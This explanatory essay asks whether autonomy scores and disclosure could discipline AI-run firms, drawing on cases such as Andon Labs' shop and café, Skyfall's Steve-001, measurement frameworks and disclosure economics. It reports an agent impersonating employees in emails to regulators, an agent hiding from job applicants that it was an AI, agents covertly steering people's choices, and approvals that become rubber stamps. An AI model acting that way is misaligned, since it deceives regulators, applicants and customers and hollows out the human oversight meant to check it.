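# Can ratings and public disclosure discipline autonomous businesses?

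## What is an autonomous business, and how could public information govern it?

An autonomous business is a firm in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions, and people step in rarely or only at set points. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal someone has given it by doing things like sending emails, placing orders, setting prices and interviewing job applicants. By late 2026 a few small firms of this kind were doing business with the public. One proposal for governing them relies more on publicity than on permits or inspectors. Someone would publish how autonomous each firm is, and customers, business partners and investors would reward or punish firms by choosing which ones to deal with.

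Most firms that use AI are not autonomous businesses. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) distinguishes AI-augmented firms from autonomous business models. In an augmented firm, software does well-defined jobs at scale and people make the overarching decisions. For example, an online retailer may let a model pick the products each visitor sees, while its managers still choose the merchandise and write the pricing rules. In an autonomous model, agents run the business day to day, responding to customers, adjusting prices and stock, and tailoring the marketing. Owners still set goals and limits.

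The number of employees is therefore a poor guide to whether a business is autonomous. A café with many baristas can be an autonomous business if an agent decides what they sell and when they work, while a consultant who works alone with a chatbot does not run one. Bohnsack and de Wet describe a continuum between the augmented firm and the autonomous one, and real firms fall at points along it that are hard to classify.

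### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents behave when they run real organizations, opened two of the best-known autonomous businesses in April 2026. The first was Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. The company took on a three-year lease and put Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. It gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to run the shop profitably. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna chose the goods, prices and opening hours, created the branding, recruited the workers and ordered a mural. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit.

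The café, in Stockholm, has an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and started with a little over $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas make the coffee and take Mona's instructions over Slack, a messaging service. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales.

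Both agents ordered the wrong quantities of stock. Luna ordered too many candles early on, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered so much bread that it went to waste, and on others so little that the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited "context window", the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Once an old order drops out of that window, the agent may place it again.

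The owner bore the loss from the wasted gloves, but other errors affected people outside the firm. Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. When Luna recruited staff for the shop, it did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. RetailWire, a retail trade site, quotes Luna's explanation that leading with this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That is only a model's guess about how people would react, but the agent withheld the fact because it might change applicants' choices, which is the reason to publish it.

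The shop's first dismissal, in August, shows how hard it can be to tell how much people still decided. Headlines said Luna had fired a worker who was late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan reports a more complicated sequence. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual step. Staff at Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An observer could fairly count this as an AI decision, because Luna wrote the rule and recommended the dismissal, or as a human one, because people chose the moment, asked the question and gave final approval.

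A business's description of itself is also an unreliable guide to how autonomous it is. Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and signed Luna's motto with the title "Owner". But Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs every worker, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone. Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The company has been open about much of this in interviews, but a shopper who read only the website would get the wrong idea.

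### Steve-001

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, designed its system, Steve-001, around human checkpoints. Steve-001 is a network of agents that runs small digital businesses Skyfall has bought. In its launch release of November 9, 2026, Skyfall says that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Before an agent acts, a "policy engine" checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against a list of rules. The engine then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might, for instance, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for anything larger.

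The results so far are mixed. Skyfall had been running two businesses on Steve for a little over two months and a third for a week, and it calls the third too new to judge. The first business's monthly revenue grew 2.3-fold over the last quarter, which is impressive, but a quarter may be longer than Steve had been in charge, and the release gives no dollar amounts. The release states that the second business's revenue has "stabilized" after five years of decline and that new customers are arriving. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on figures the company provided before the launch, reports that revenue at the second business was still 3% below its level at purchase, a figure the release omits. Both descriptions can be true, but someone who read only the release would probably think the business was doing better than someone who read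 the article would.

Steve also rewrites parts of itself. During a website update, two agents kept handing the same job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to finish it. Steve then changed its setup so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. The owner's rules limit such changes, but a published description of how the firm makes decisions could still go out of date even if no person had changed anything.

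### What goes missing with the staff

People in an ordinary firm can get in the way of a bad decision. A buyer may query a strange order, a clerk may refuse to send a letter in a colleague's name, and an accountant may resign or call a journalist. A manager tempted to cut corners may hold back to protect their career. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, written for the World Economic Forum, Duet observes that AI agents lack the legal accountability, moral responsibility and reputational incentives of regular employees. Because agents by default have neither a human employee's caution nor anything to lose, the organization has to restrain them from outside.

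Much of this checking happens informally, as the Stockholm baristas show. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the agent managing the café, ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would likely explode. The staff later put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of the customers, which was a joke but also showed the public how the management performs.

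A software business under Steve may have nobody to build such a shelf. Stanciuc cites an earlier report that any workers at a company Skyfall bought would receive a "generous departure package". Once they leave, only the owner and the agents see inside the firm. For now, a human company holds the lease or owns the accounts for each of these businesses. A 2026 proposal in Delaware would create a legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company, that an AI agent could manage.

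However, agents leave records that human managers rarely do. Steve's policy engine attaches the matching rule to each decision, and conversation logs made it possible to establish who prompted the dismissal in San Francisco. An outsider with access to such logs could learn more about an autonomous business than about a conventional one, but the firm holds the logs and chooses what to show.

### The chain from a score to a change in conduct

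Economists call it an information asymmetry when a seller knows something about quality or risk that the buyer does not. The remedies differ mainly in who provides the information. Disclosure means that a firm publishes facts about itself, by choice or because the law requires it. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes a very pure form of disclosure, a large screen in the café that shows its revenue and balance in real time and explains the experiment. A rating is an outside body's judgment of a firm on a stated scale, like a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Certification is an outside body's statement that a firm meets a stated standard, so the result is yes or no. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café passed a Swedish labor inspection, which is close to certification, although an inspector enforces the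 law and a certifier usually does not.

An autonomy score would be a published number, level or profile of how much of a firm's decision-making happens without human judgment. It could come from the firm or from a rater. Either way its force would depend on market discipline, the pressure on a firm to change its conduct because customers, partners or investors leave, pay less or demand better terms. The proposal needs five things to happen:

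1. Someone measures how autonomous the firm is.
2. Someone publishes the result.
3. Outsiders notice it and understand it.
4. They act on it.
5. The firm changes what it does.

The chain fails if any link fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain would then hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Existing and planned disclosures fall short in different ways. Skyfall plans public dashboards that show each business's goals, metrics, decisions and agent activity, far more than most companies publish. But the dashboards withhold the businesses' names, so customers can't tell which one describes the firm they buy from and can't act on what it shows. The café's customers know which business its screen describes, but the revenue and balance on it don't reveal who decides what. Even if customers stayed away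 because of the AI, the owner might carry on, since Duet reports that profit is not the aim of these experiments. Nobody has shown whether Mona's management, the menu or the competition explains the café's poor trade.

It is also unclear whether public information would push businesses toward more human control or less. The proposal makes most sense if outsiders prefer human judgment, or at least want proof of good supervision where it is missing. But Andon Market advertises its AI ownership, and Skyfall invites founders to hand over startups to run "100% autonomously" in the same release that reserves important decisions for a human owner. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That is harsh, since the company does publish its failures. Still, a firm that depends partly on public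 curiosity could use a high autonomy score as advertising, and would be tempted to exaggerate its autonomy, a practice usually called AI-washing.

Different audiences would want different facts. Customers want to know whether a person can reverse a wrong charge and whether to believe the shop's claims about its goods; RetailWire notes a report that Luna had indicated the store sold tea, which it did not. Job applicants want to know who will set their hours and who can dismiss them. Suppliers want to know whether an agent's order binds the firm and whether the employee named at the foot of an email actually wrote it. Insurers and investors would look at how much an agent can spend before anyone checks, and how much of a reported rise in revenue is due to the agent. A single score cannot convey all of this, and many customers would find it less useful than the phone number of a person who can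 issue refunds.

No autonomy score for whole firms appears to be in general public use. Duet presents a related idea, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which records in one place what an agent may do, in which contexts, under what conditions and with whose oversight. But each profile covers a particular deployment, and the same agent can have different profiles for different workflows. A score for the whole firm would have to combine many such profiles, and its designers would have to decide how to weigh a thousand automatic refunds against one dismissal.

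## What would an autonomy score measure?

An autonomy score can change greatly depending on how it weighs routine decisions against important ones. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions and spends $100,000 in a week. Its agents make 970 of the decisions alone, and people approve the other 30, which account for $90,000 of the spending. The firm is 97% autonomous by count (970 ÷ 1,000) but 10% autonomous by value ($10,000 ÷ $100,000). The figures differ because the decisions the agents made alone cost about $10 each on average, while the ones people approved averaged $3,000.

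Weighting decisions by value would reflect the money at stake but miss important decisions that have no price. Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, and Luna did not tell job applicants that it was an AI. Neither action cost anything, so the score would ignore both. Counting decisions instead would require somebody to decide whether an order for twelve kinds of bread is one decision or twelve.

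Researchers have proposed several ways to measure autonomy, mostly for a single agent or a software system. None fully solves this problem for a firm.

### The role left to the user

One approach looks at an agent's design. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the part that the user still plays:

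1. Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both of them plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences or expertise.
4. Approver: the agent works alone and comes to the user for sign-off.
5. Observer: the user only watches.

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and task the same and change only the division of work, to show that autonomy is a choice. In their example, an agent helps a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. At level 2, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan and revises it when the user objects. A firm can therefore run a very capable model at level 1 or let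 a weak one do a simple job unsupervised. Since someone at the firm chose how autonomous its agents are, outsiders can reasonably ask who and why.

The levels fit an agent with one user and one kind of task, but a firm is harder to place. The staff of Andon Labs are approvers for Luna's significant purchases and observers for most of the rest. Under Skyfall's rules, Steve might issue a $20 refund at level 5 and a $50 refund at level 4 within the same minute. Averaging doesn't help because the levels are ranks, not quantities, so it isn't useful to call a firm level 3 if it makes half its decisions at level 1 and half at level 5.

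Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI. An agent that gets approval for every step from a coordinating agent would therefore have low autonomy, even if no person had looked at its work for a month. A score for firms would have to count only human involvement.

### What the code allows

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the code that connects a language model to its tools to rate five attributes of a system as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two concern impact: which actions the system can take, and how tightly its computing environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether developers fixed the agents' interactions in advance, how often the agents consult a person, and how well people can see what the system is doing. On actions, for example, a system that can only converse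 rates low, and one that can write and run its own code rates high.

An inspector never has to run the agent, which avoids the cost and risks of a live test. Three researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. For human involvement, they put seven of the ten in the most autonomous category, where agents never consult the user. Their ratings agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the actions an agent can take, however, kappa was only 0.30. That is discouraging, because outsiders probably most need to know what an agent can do, and three specialists with the source code often disagreed about it.

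Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capacity to act, which they call "agency", so they would not count impact as autonomy. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A customer would want to know both, which is a reason to report them separately.

Code inspection suits a piece of software better than a business. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it misses behavior that emerges only in use, and it has other limits when applied to a business. The code may show that Steve notifies the owner of a decision, but not whether the owner reads the notifications. Someone would also have to inspect the code again each time Steve rewrote its own setup.

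### What the agents do in operation

Logs of actual work avoid some of these problems. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score for supply chains built from two rates. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agents set for themselves, as opposed to tasks that someone handed them. The consultation rate (CR) is the share of tasks on which the agents ask someone outside for information or approval. The autonomy score (AS) combines them:

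AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Whoever uses the score chooses them, and a safety-critical business might give more weight to consultation.

Very different operations can get the same score. With equal weights, agents that set 90% of their own tasks but consult on 60% of them score 0.65 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). Agents that set only 30% of their tasks and never consult anyone also score 0.65 (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1). A supplier worried about unauthorized orders would view the two very differently.

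Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a classic simulation of a supply chain. A factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each hold stock and order more from the business above them. An order takes two weeks to arrive and the delivery takes two more, so it is easy to order too much or too little. A language model ran each business for ten simulated weeks. In each run, the researchers gave one business instructions for one of five levels of autonomy and kept the other three at the middle level. They ran each combination twelve times, for a total of 240 runs.

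More autonomy did not consistently improve performance. For the distributor, a rise in the score from 0 to 1 was associated with costs about €211 lower (p = 0.028). For the retailer, it was associated with costs about €68 higher (p = 0.018) and a smaller share of orders filled. The factory and the wholesaler showed no clear effect. The evidence for any effect is weak because a strict correction for testing four businesses would require p-values below 0.0125, and neither result meets that threshold. All four agents also missed their goal of filling at least 95% of orders, with average rates ranging from 29% (the retailer) to 82% (the factory).

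The "user" in the simulation was a line of code that approved every request. This kept consultations from affecting the results, but it also meant that the experiment involved no human judgment and could not detect any benefit from it. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that businesses close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight, but their data can't support that. Each consultation still lowered the autonomy score as much as consulting a real person would have.

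This method would be the easiest to apply to a firm, because it needs only task logs and its results can be summed across many agents. But it counts every task equally, so the thousand refunds would still outweigh the dismissal.

### An index for whole systems

Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, starts from something bigger than a firm: infrastructure such as power grids, financial markets and logistics networks. The paper's Autonomy Index is the plain average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

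AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

D is decision independence, the share of operational decisions that go ahead without human override. E is execution autonomy, the extent to which the system carries out its own decisions. R is real-time responsiveness, the system's ability to adjust to feedback from its surroundings. M is the system's capacity to modify itself, for example by updating its parameters or decision policies. Nogay assigns 0.80 to finance and manufacturing and 0.65 to smart grids, but only as illustrations, so nobody yet knows how the index behaves on real data.

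Equal weights can give the same score to a firm where people overrule most of the agents' decisions and a firm where they overrule none. Take two invented firms. At the first, agents make every decision, carry it out and respond to events, but their owner does not let them modify themselves. D, E and R are 1 and M is 0, so the index is 0.75. At the second, people override 70% of the agents' decisions, so D is 0.3, while E, R and M are each 0.9. The index is again 0.75. If D had half the weight and the other parts a sixth each, the first firm would score 0.83 and the second 0.60.

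A household thermostat acts without human override, carries out its own decisions and responds to feedback, so on a literal reading it scores 0.75, the same as the firm run entirely by agents. Averaging also lets a firm lower its index by as much as 0.25 by freezing its model, without returning any decisions to people. D and E overlap, since an agent that decides without interference usually acts without it too, so the index largely counts the same thing twice.

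### What the AI labs have published

The closest existing measure to an autonomy score for an organization comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic is not an autonomous business, and the measure covers only its AI research and development, but the company is publicly disclosing how much of that work AI leads.

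The scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, found that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead (AL4) means to complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large pieces under close human direction. None was fully autonomous. When autonomy changes this fast, an annual score would be out of date for most of the year.

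The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This is efficient, but it means Anthropic uses its own model to judge how much it relies on that model. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

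The research organization at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor in November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. That is about 85% of all workdays (5.7 ÷ 6.7), but it is not comparable to Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI's figure measures effort and Anthropic's measures who leads. An agent can work for days on a question that a person chose. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

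An overall share of AI-led tasks can also hide how those tasks are distributed, which matters most. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may have some part in most of a lab's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. Suppose a lab has ten projects of ten tasks each and AI leads 26 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every project, with people involved throughout, or it might lead every task in two projects and six tasks elsewhere. The published figure is 26% either way. A café's overall share could likewise hide that people check the bread orders but nobody checks the hiring.

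### When approval is a formality

All of these measures depend on how substantive the human involvement is. In the earlier example of a firm that is 97% autonomous by count and 10% by value, a person approves the 30 large decisions. If that person accepts the agent's first suggestion within seconds, the approvals may mean nothing. Reclassifying those decisions as autonomous would raise the figure by count from 97% to 100%, but could raise the figure by value from 10% to 100%.

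The existing formulas score such clicks differently. Trumpler and colleagues' consultation rate counts each one as human control. Nogay's decision independence is based on overrides, and since the approver never overrode anything, D would be 1. For the same week of business, the first formula would show a person watching over the biggest decisions, while the second would show no human control at all.

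Speed alone doesn't prove negligence, since a manager needs only seconds to approve the monthly rent. A record with no rejections might come from an excellent agent or from an approver who has stopped reading. A trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues gives reason to worry about the approver. In it, people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The percentage alone doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is high enough that a signature shouldn't count as evidence of independent judgment.

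Records can also overstate autonomy. In a log, the dismissal in San Francisco might look like a person rubber-stamping Luna's recommendation, although the lab's staff had prompted that recommendation.

A better test, proposed by Pistillo and colleagues, is to mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and publish the share that people reject. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If the approver in the example rejected eight of ten planted orders, one could say, very roughly, that effective human review covered 72% of the firm's spending (0.9 × 0.8); with one rejection in ten, the figure would be 9%. People who know that a test is coming may pay more attention than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well the firm's reviewers normally perform. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test like this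 for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading labs.

### What autonomy is not

A high score is neither a warning nor a mark of quality. Trumpler and colleagues say that their score does not measure intelligence or the quality of decisions. An agent with the same freedom as Mona but a better memory might have ordered the right number of gloves.

Safety depends on what a firm does as well as on who makes its decisions. A greeting card shop and a pesticide maker could both be 97% autonomous, but only the pesticide maker could poison its neighbors. Cihon and colleagues usefully consider impact, but their ratings cover what software can do to computers and networks. A firm's score would also need to include its physical products and its customers.

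Legal accountability is also separate from autonomy. If Luna's share of the decisions rose from 80% to 100%, the shop's landlord and staff could still sue Andon Labs. A firm with little AI and no assets could be much less able to pay its debts.

Finally, an autonomy percentage doesn't measure how easily people can stop a firm or correct its mistakes. An owner who approves nothing in advance may still have a reliable off switch and a policy of refunding any mistake within a week, while an owner who approves every large payment may have no way to recall one. Some actions, such as emailing a regulator, can't be undone at all. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how long people take to notice a problem and fix it. In an example they give from OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours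 to shut the run down.

### One number or several

There are good arguments for a single number. Shoppers can remember it and use it to compare twenty businesses, and it is easy to repeat. Anthropic published measurements of three different things, but the headlines of an IT之家 article and of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, both featured the same 26%. With a profile of several measures, a firm can advertise whichever one makes it look best, and readers still have to decide how much weight to give each.

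Autonomy and ability are both very uneven within an organization. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% figure is therefore of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent for one of those jobs. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions of an agent, alongside others such as learning and consistency over time. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that no single measure can reliably capture how far a lab has handed its work to AI.

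A short profile of the firm in the example might look like this. All the entries except the 97% and the 10% are invented to show the kind of fact that would be useful.

| Measure | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions that agents make alone, by count | 97% |
| Spending that agents commit alone | 10% |
| Planted errors that human approvers reject | 1 in 10 |
| Areas where no person takes part | Refunds, pricing, job advertisements |
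| Most an agent can spend before a person looks | $500 |
| Time a person needs to halt all agents | 3 hours |

The profile has the stronger case, mainly because an average can hide the facts a reader needs. In this table, the 10% looks reassuring only when read without the line below it, and a single number would blend the two. Nor could that number serve as a simple grade, because some buyers may seek out AI-run firms while others avoid them. The objection about flattering lines is serious, but requiring every firm to publish the same fixed list in full would answer much of it.

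Most customers still won't read six lines before buying a coffee. A single plain statement, such as "A person reviews every dismissal and every payment above $500", would serve them better than a percentage. An inspector could check that statement against the records, and could plant a few bad payments to see whether the reviewer catches them.

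## Under what conditions does disclosure discipline a firm?

A shop can post a notice promising that a person reviews every payment above $500. Since 1970, economists have learned a good deal about when a firm will volunteer such a promise and when it will keep it. Their models do not include AI agents, so any conclusion about autonomous businesses is an inference from them.

### When buyers cannot see quality

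Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can shrink or disappear when only sellers know the quality of what they are selling. In a rescaled version of his used-car example, quality ranges from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. Owners value a car at $1 per point of quality and buyers value it at $1.50, so every car should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars must have the same price. At $60, only owners of cars below 60 want to sell. Those cars have an average quality of 30, worth $45 to a buyer, so nobody pays $60. At $45, the better cars leave the market, the average falls to 22.5, and buyers would pay only $33.75. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no car sells.

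This can happen even if no seller lies. When some sellers do pass off bad goods as good, Akerlof counts both the cheated buyers' losses and the trade that honest sellers lose as costs of dishonesty.

The supervision of AI agents could suffer from the same problem. Suppose two online shops charge the same prices, but one pays a person $4,000 a month to check what its agent tells customers. If customers can't see the difference, the careful shop pays for all the checking, while much of the benefit goes to AI-run shops in general, because people trust them a little more. The shop would make more money without the reviewer. The comparison with used cars is loose, since customers do find out whether a parcel arrived and can shop elsewhere next time. It fits better when people buy only once or never learn of the harm, such as when an agent leaks their address.

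### How silence can give a firm away

If sellers can prove their quality, the good ones have a reason to do so. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but may reveal as little as he likes. If he says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

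The same reasoning applies to a group of firms whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, with customers who pay $1 for each point they expect. If every firm stays silent, customers expect 50 and pay $50. Every firm above 50 can then charge more by disclosing. Once they do, the silent firms average 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average falls to 12.5, and so on. After seven rounds, only firms below 1 are still silent.

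A short proof shows that the process cannot stop partway. Suppose that firms below some threshold t stayed silent. Customers would pay them t/2, but a firm just below t could get almost t by disclosing, so it would disclose unless t were 0. Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

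In Grossman's model, unraveling works even though the seller has no competitors and will never meet the customer again, which gives him every reason to mislead. It could therefore work on a firm that is the only one of its kind. Grossman concluded that there is no case for requiring disclosure by law where it costs nothing, but he urged "extreme caution" about extending this to costly disclosure. He also saw a possible use for such laws when a product can go wrong in so many ways that buyers don't know what to ask. Most customers of an AI-run shop are probably in that position.

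When quality is too hard to describe or prove, a firm can guarantee a result instead. Suppose an order is worth $100 to a customer if the agent handles it correctly and $40 if it doesn't. If the firm pays $60 for every botched order, the customer is equally well off either way and no longer needs to know how good the agent is. The guarantee would cost $0.60 per order for a firm that botches 1% of its orders and $12 for one that botches 20%. In Grossman's model, buyers infer that a seller who offers less than full cover has low quality. Many customers would find such a guarantee more useful than an autonomy score, although it only covers errors they can demonstrate and is worthless if the firm can't pay.

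### Where unraveling stops

Disclosure often costs money. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that even a fixed cost leaves some firms silent. In the example above, suppose that disclosing costs $10. A firm at the threshold t gets t − 10 if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't, which are equal when t is 20. Firms below 20 stay silent, and customers pay them $10. If disclosing costs $30, the threshold rises to 60, and at $50 no firm discloses. Customers can't assume the worst of a silent firm when disclosure is costly, because it may be a decent firm that would spend more on disclosing than it would gain.

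For a small autonomous business, the expense could be serious. The Stockholm café usually had fewer than ten purchases a day in November. At that rate, an annual audit costing $3,000 would add more than $1 to the cost of each purchase over 300 days. Verrecchia also considered the harm of telling competitors something useful. An autonomous business has to worry about thieves as well. If it publishes that its agents issue refunds of up to $30 without approval, cheats can keep their claims within that limit.

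Unraveling also stops if a silent firm might have nothing to disclose, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose a quarter of firms have never measured their quality, and customers can't tell which ones. Firms that have measured their quality and found it below 33 can then stay silent and be mistaken for firms that haven't. Half of the silent firms don't know their quality and average 50, while the other half do and average about 17. Customers therefore pay a silent firm about $33 for its product, and a firm at 33 gains nothing by disclosing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows more generally that when buyers are unsure what the seller knows, the seller always withholds some information.

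Many firms that use agents have probably never measured how autonomous they are. But agents leave logs, so a firm run by agents has less excuse for not knowing than a firm run by people. It would have even less if anyone could calculate autonomy from those logs with a standard formula. However, a firm whose agents rewrite their own setup, as Steve's do, could truthfully say that last quarter's figure no longer applies.

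These two explanations for silence affect a firm's share price differently. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers publish only sufficiently good news in both cases. If investors know that the manager is informed but disclosure is costly, the stock trades below its expected cash flows. If they doubt that the manager is informed, the stock can trade above them. A listed company might therefore benefit from seeming not to know how much its agents decide.

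### Buyers who take silence at face value

The theory requires demanding reasoning from buyers, who have to ask why a firm is silent and what it would have said if it had good news. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough when information was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback.

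*Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on that game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or said nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a higher guess, and the second for a more accurate one. In theory, silence should mean a 1, but players revealed only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s, compared with 57.2% of all numbers. The guesses after a silence were close to 3, the average of the five numbers. That was much too high, because if the five numbers came up equally often, about 78% of the silences hid a 1 or a 2.

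People can learn to interpret nondisclosure more accurately. Farina and Leccese report that in several experiments, including a version of Jin and colleagues' experiment that gave players feedback, the gap between theory and behavior tended to close as players gained experience. Customers of a shop that doesn't disclose how autonomous it is rarely get that kind of feedback, because they never find out. An insurer that sees claims from hundreds of firms is better placed to learn what nondisclosure implies about a firm.

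Farina and Leccese also tried the game with two secret numbers, so that a player could reveal one and hide the other. The share of 1s and 2s that players revealed doubled, to 33.4%. The players who chose what to reveal expected the guesser to be more suspicious of a blank, especially one beside a disclosed number, but guessers were no more suspicious than before. A fixed list of facts about a firm, with any blanks visible, might therefore draw out more bad news than a single score would, at least until firms learned that customers don't mind the blanks.

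### When customers want opposite things

Customers disagree about whether autonomy is desirable. Some enjoy dealing with an AI-run shop or like getting an answer at 3 a.m., while others want a person in charge. Economists call such an attribute horizontal because buyers rank it differently. Quality is vertical because all buyers prefer more of it, just as everyone who buys apples wants more of them. Grossman assumed that all buyers were identical and acknowledged that his result was hard to extend to many types.

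Sun (2011), in *Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes*, shows why a firm can profit from staying silent in this situation. In a version of that model with invented figures, a firm has 100 potential customers, whose ideal levels of autonomy are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each would pay $100 for a perfect match and $1 less for every point of mismatch. If the firm is fully autonomous, at 100, and reveals its position, its best price is $50. The half of potential customers whose ideal is 50 or more buy, and the firm takes in $2,500.

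Now suppose the firm says nothing, and customers know it is at either 0 or 100 but think the two equally likely. A customer whose ideal is 20 faces a mismatch of either 20 or 80, which averages 50. The average is also 50 for every other customer, so all 100 will pay $50 and the firm takes in $5,000, twice what it earns when it discloses its position.

Firms can also give partial answers, and *Information Unraveling Revisited* (Celik, 2014) explains how a rational buyer would interpret them. On a scale of 0 to 100, a firm at 30 and a firm at 70 might both report "between 30 and 70". The buyer should infer that the firm is at one end of that range, because a firm nearer the middle would have reported a narrower one. Buyers therefore learn how far a firm is from the middle but not always on which side, which is the important part for someone who wants a human manager. The more buyers care about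 getting a good match, the more firms reveal their exact position.

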